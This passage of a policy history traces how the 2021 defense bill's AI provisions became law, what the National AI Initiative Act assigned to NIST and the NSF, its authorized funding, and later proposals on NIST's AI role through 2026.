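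As a compromise, Wicker proposed adding to the NDAA his own bill, which would limit Section 230 without repealing it, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2020). Axios called the plan a long shot. A Senate aide told Bloomberg Government that the text under discussion closely resembled Wicker's Online Freedom and Viewpoint Diversity Act (*Trump Threatens to Veto Defense Bill Without Tech Shield Changes*). Wicker said he was in talks with the White House and did not think Trump would carry out his veto threat, Good Morning America reported.

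The compromise defense bill left Section 230 in place, The Hill reported in *Lawmakers release compromise defense bill without Section 230 repeal*. The Senate passed the bill by 84 to 13, according to CBS News, but Trump vetoed it on December 23. He complained in his veto message that the bill did not make "any meaningful changes to Section 230" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2020).

Congress needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override Trump's veto. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, according to the Speaker's Press Office's *Pelosi Statement on Congress's Veto Override of National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). The Senate voted 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, and the bill became law. It was the first time Congress had overridden a Trump veto, according to Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021). If the override had failed, the AI provisions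 would almost certainly have failed too, because that Congress ended two days later.

Wicker voted to override, even though the bill contained nothing on Section 230. He had signed the motion to end debate, according to the Congressional Record (2021). Cantwell, Young, Heinrich, Portman, Schatz and Peters also voted to override. Markey, who had cosponsored Cantwell's AI bill, voted no, and Gardner was absent. The vote is weak evidence of any senator's views on AI, because the AI provisions were a small part of a $740 billion defense bill.

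### The committee's December release

After the Senate passed the compromise in December, the Senate Commerce Committee announced which of its measures were in the bill. In the announcement, *Annual Defense Bill Including Commerce Committee Priorities Clears Senate*, Wicker praised investment in research and "next-generation technologies", then discussed cybersecurity, the Coast Guard and the maritime industry, but did not mention AI.

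The committee described six bills in detail, including the Industries of the Future Act. It listed S. 1558, S. 3771 and S. 3891 further down, by number and title only, under "Other Committee bills", along with measures on firefighters' equipment and Arctic shipping. Wicker had introduced at least four of the six featured bills, which may explain the order better than any judgment about AI. It doesn't explain the order fully, because the lower group also included his bill on an advisory committee for shippers.

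The list is also unreliable as a legislative history. The committee said it had "reported out" all eleven other bills, but it had never voted on S. 1558, and it had approved S. 3771 and S. 3891 without reporting them to the Senate. The release also omits H.R. 6216, the House bill that gave the AI division its name.

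## What the National AI Initiative Act gave NIST and the NSF

The National AI Initiative Act required the president to run a national AI program for ten years, until January 1, 2031, and gave several agencies new work in research, standards and education. Inside Global Tech's legal summary, *AI Update* (2021), called the defense law's AI provisions the most substantial federal legislation on AI to date. The act took most of its structure from H.R. 6216, the House bill. It took much of NIST's mission and one NSF grant program from S. 3891, which Wicker cosponsored, but none of that bill's spending figures.

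### What the act set up

The act defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Congress took this definition word for word from H.R. 6216. It describes systems, whereas Trump's 2019 order defined AI as a set of federal investments, and it is broad enough to cover a spam filter. Congress still relies on the definition, which a 2026 bill on AI standards borrows.

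The act required OSTP to create a National AI Initiative Office to support the program and deal with the public, and to set up a committee of agencies. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan, which it must update at least every three years. It also reports to Congress each year on the agencies' spending. H.R. 6216 had listed more than a dozen agencies for the committee, but the final text, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), lets OSTP and the agencies decide its membership.

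Negotiators also changed the program's purposes. H.R. 6216 included maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people". The law omits this purpose and adds coordinating civilian AI research with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The change suits a defense bill, though civilian agencies still got most of the tasks.

The Commerce secretary appoints a separate advisory committee of outside experts. Its subjects include jobs, competitiveness, legal responsibility for what AI systems do, and progress toward artificial general intelligence. A subcommittee advises on police use of AI, including bias in facial recognition. In 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* credited Cantwell and Young's FUTURE of AI Act with creating the advisory committee. That bill never got past Wicker's committee, and H.R. 6216 already provided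 for a committee with the same name. But the law resembles Cantwell's bill in assigning the committee to the Commerce Department and in covering the police, so she can reasonably claim part of the credit.

The act also created the task force on shared computing that Portman and Heinrich had proposed. The House had already included the proposal in its defense bill, according to *Legislative Roundup* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says in its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* that it had a leading role in shaping the idea. University researchers stood to gain directly from the shared computing, since they would be its main users.

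### Where NIST's mission came from

The table compares the U.S. Senate substitute, H.R. 6216 as introduced, and the enacted NIST section. This comparison is the best available test of how much S. 3891 mattered.

| Subject | S. 3891 substitute | H.R. 6216 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk-mitigation framework" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guidelines for testing data and applications for bias | Yes | No, but bias is one topic of its framework | Both |
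| AI that standards should promote | "Reliable, robust, and trustworthy" | "Trustworthy" | "Trustworthy" |
| Voluntary risk management framework, due in two years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on sharing data, due in one year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorized for NIST over five years | $1.25 billion | $391 million | $391 million |

The four clauses of NIST's mission in the U.S. Code follow S. 3891 almost word for word. They direct the agency to advance frameworks and standards for AI and to support a risk-mitigation framework, standards for trustworthy AI, and guidelines for bias testing. NIST's duty to take part in technical standards bodies also comes from S. 3891, as do the section's number and heading. The main change was to shorten "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", a phrase Trump had already used in his 2019 order, to "trustworthy".

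H.R. 6216 supplied most of the detail: the voluntary framework, the guidance on data sharing, a long list of research topics and the funding amounts. Negotiators made some of it optional, changing "shall" to "may" in the House provisions for NIST to support research on trustworthy AI and produce data sets. They also replaced H.R. 6216's reference to reducing risks "to" AI systems, such as an attack on a model, with risks "from" them, such as a model that treats people unfairly. This may only have corrected a drafting mistake, but it made clear that the framework was meant to protect people as well as AI systems.

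The law therefore gives NIST two overlapping duties, one from each bill. NIST must support a risk-mitigation framework, with no deadline, and develop a risk management framework, with a deadline and detailed requirements for its contents. It could meet both duties with a single document. The duplication is good evidence that negotiators joined two texts, since someone drafting the law from scratch would be unlikely to include both duties.

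H.R. 6216 gave NIST its AI tasks "as part of the Initiative", but S. 3891 put them in the agency's own governing statute, and the final law followed it. They have no expiry date of their own there, so they should outlast the ten-year initiative.

Negotiators left out S. 3891's $250-million-a-year research program at NIST, along with the test bed it required. In August 2022, Congress allowed NIST to set up test beds but did not require any.

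Matching words show which draft the negotiators used, but not who insisted on it. When the compromise passed the House, the House Science Committee's leaders thanked the Senate Commerce Committee first in *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020). This suggests that Wicker's committee took a real part in the talks, but it doesn't establish that Wicker wrote the NIST mission.

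### The NSF's institutes and grants

S. 3891 had much less effect on the research institutes, where the law follows H.R. 6216. Any agency may fund an institute, and the law omits the Senate bill's minimum of six institutes and its limit of $50 million a year for each. The law and the House bill list nearly the same permitted uses for the money, including software engineering support, and have nearly the same rule that awards last five years and can be renewed. The law added a ban on awards to institutes outside the United States.

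The NSF and the Agriculture Department announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, four months before the act became law. Each was to receive about $20 million over five years, or about $4 million a year, a small fraction of what S. 3891 would have allowed. By May 2023 there were 25 institutes, and in July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million for the program. The act gave the institutes a firmer legal basis, but they would probably have existed without it.

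One NSF program did come from S. 3891. It was a five-year pilot of quick grants for "rapidly evolving, high priority topics", starting with AI. The law's wording is close to the Senate bill's but stricter about later topics. The bill allowed topics that were either fast-moving or important to the economy and security, while the law requires both. The five years ended on January 1, 2026, after which the NSF had to assess the pilot and could continue it if it had worked.

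The rest of the NSF section is mostly about training and recruiting people. The foundation must fund AI education from primary school to postdoctoral training and help universities recruit AI researchers. Universities eligible for this help include historically Black colleges and those in states that receive little NSF money, such as Mississippi. The NSF must also offer fellowships in technology ethics and report to Congress on whether grant applicants should have to describe the ethical risks of their work.

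### Money authorized and money provided

The act authorized these sums, in millions of dollars, for the three main agencies. The totals are calculated from the yearly figures.

| Fiscal year | NIST | NSF | Department of Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.0 | 868.0 | 200.0 | 1,132.0 |
| 2022 | 70.4 | 911.4 | 214.0 | 1,195.8 |
| 2023 | 77.4 | 957.0 | 229.0 | 1,263.4 |
| 2024 | 85.2 | 1,004.8 | 245.0 | 1,335.0 |
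| 2025 | 93.7 | 1,055.1 | 262.2 | 1,410.9 |
| **Five years** | **390.7** | **4,796.3** | **1,150.1** | **6,337.1** |

Horn's House floor amendment of July 2020, printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendments En Bloc No. 2 offered by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2020), authorized the same amounts for 2021 but nothing for later years. The final law extended the authorizations to five years, and its schedule for NIST was identical to the one in H.R. 6216.

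Much of the $6.3 billion would have paid for work already under way. The NSF's director had told Wicker's committee in January 2020 that the foundation spent $500 million on AI the previous year, so the $868 million for 2021 was an increase of about three-quarters at most. The act appropriated none of this money. After it passed, NIST told its outside advisers in a presentation that there were "No monies provided to carry out mandates". NIST had to start on the framework with whatever it received through the ordinary spending bills.

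The act's funding authorizations expired on September 30, 2025, but the agencies' duties continued, and Congress can still fund the work. For fiscal year 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests advanced AI models, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No law had authorized the center. The $10 million is about a ninth of what the act authorized for NIST's AI work in 2025, a rough comparison because the center does only part of that work.

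The task force on shared computing finished in January 2023 and recommended a national AI research resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF started a pilot version in January 2024. MacKenzie reported in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS* that the House had passed a funding bill with $30 million for it. That is about 7 percent of the full plan's average yearly cost, and a House vote alone does not provide the money.

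In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the resource permanent, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reports that it approved an earlier version in 2024. The resource's sponsors worry that without it, universities will be shut out of advanced research, the same worry that led Portman and Heinrich to propose the task force.

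### Does a voluntary framework matter?

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the legal deadline. The framework recommends that organizations assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them in context, measure them, and act on the results. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

The obvious objection to NIST's framework is that developers don't have to follow it. Congress required it to be voluntary and said it could not prescribe particular technology products. Even a company that adopts it can decide that a serious risk is acceptable and release the system anyway.

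Defenders reply that somebody has to work out how to measure trustworthiness before a legislature can require it. A rule passed in 2020 might have written the wrong test into law. Once NIST has an accepted framework, later laws can make parts of it compulsory.

NIST's risk management framework has acquired some legal weight. The act required the Energy Department to review its policies on AI risk and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which legislators postponed before it took effect, used the framework as a benchmark for the risk programs that companies would have to run. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defense to companies that discover their own violations through internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance or a comparable framework. Companies that don't follow such guidance are not breaking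 the Texas law for that reason alone.

Congress has moved more slowly. In May 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require federal agencies to use the framework (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill suggests that Congress had not already imposed a general duty on agencies, let alone on private developers.

The reply is right about the order of events, but that isn't enough to prove its defenders' case. NIST's framework is a guide to managing risk. A law that adopts it can require a company to have a process, and an auditor could check whether that process exists. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the auditor would need limits and tests that the framework does not contain, and NIST would have to develop those separately.

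### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The next attempt to expand NIST's role was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Commerce Committee approved in 2024 under Cantwell. It would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST. The institute would have developed voluntary guidelines and tested advanced models, while NIST, the NSF and the Energy Department would have built test beds with private companies. The bill also offered prizes for AI research and called for an alliance of democracies on AI standards.

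The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists Wicker among seven senators who led the bill and quotes five of them, but not him. As with S. 3891, his listing shows that he supported a larger role for NIST but gives little indication of whether he shaped the text.

House members had a similar bill with a different name for the proposed institute, but Congress passed neither bill. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, preferred the Senate version because it set a 90-day deadline for establishing the new institute and used the name other countries had adopted.

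Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in 2026 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Blackburn. The committee's release does not name Wicker, but that alone doesn't show that he changed his mind. The institute had become CAISI under the Trump administration, and the bill uses the new name. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would place CAISI's duties directly after the AI mission in NIST's statute. The center would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices", and the bill includes an explicit statement that it gives NIST no new enforcement power.

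The House Science Committee approved its own CAISI bill 29–0 in June 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know what the center needed. The bill would also have the center assess how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, a task that was not in the 2020 act.

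By October 2026, Cantwell had gone well beyond her own bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST write enforceable safety standards for the most advanced models, covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of human control. Developers could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. NIST would still do the technical work, as it has since 2021, but compliance would no longer be voluntary. Her proposal is a set of principles and would take effect only if Congress passed a law.
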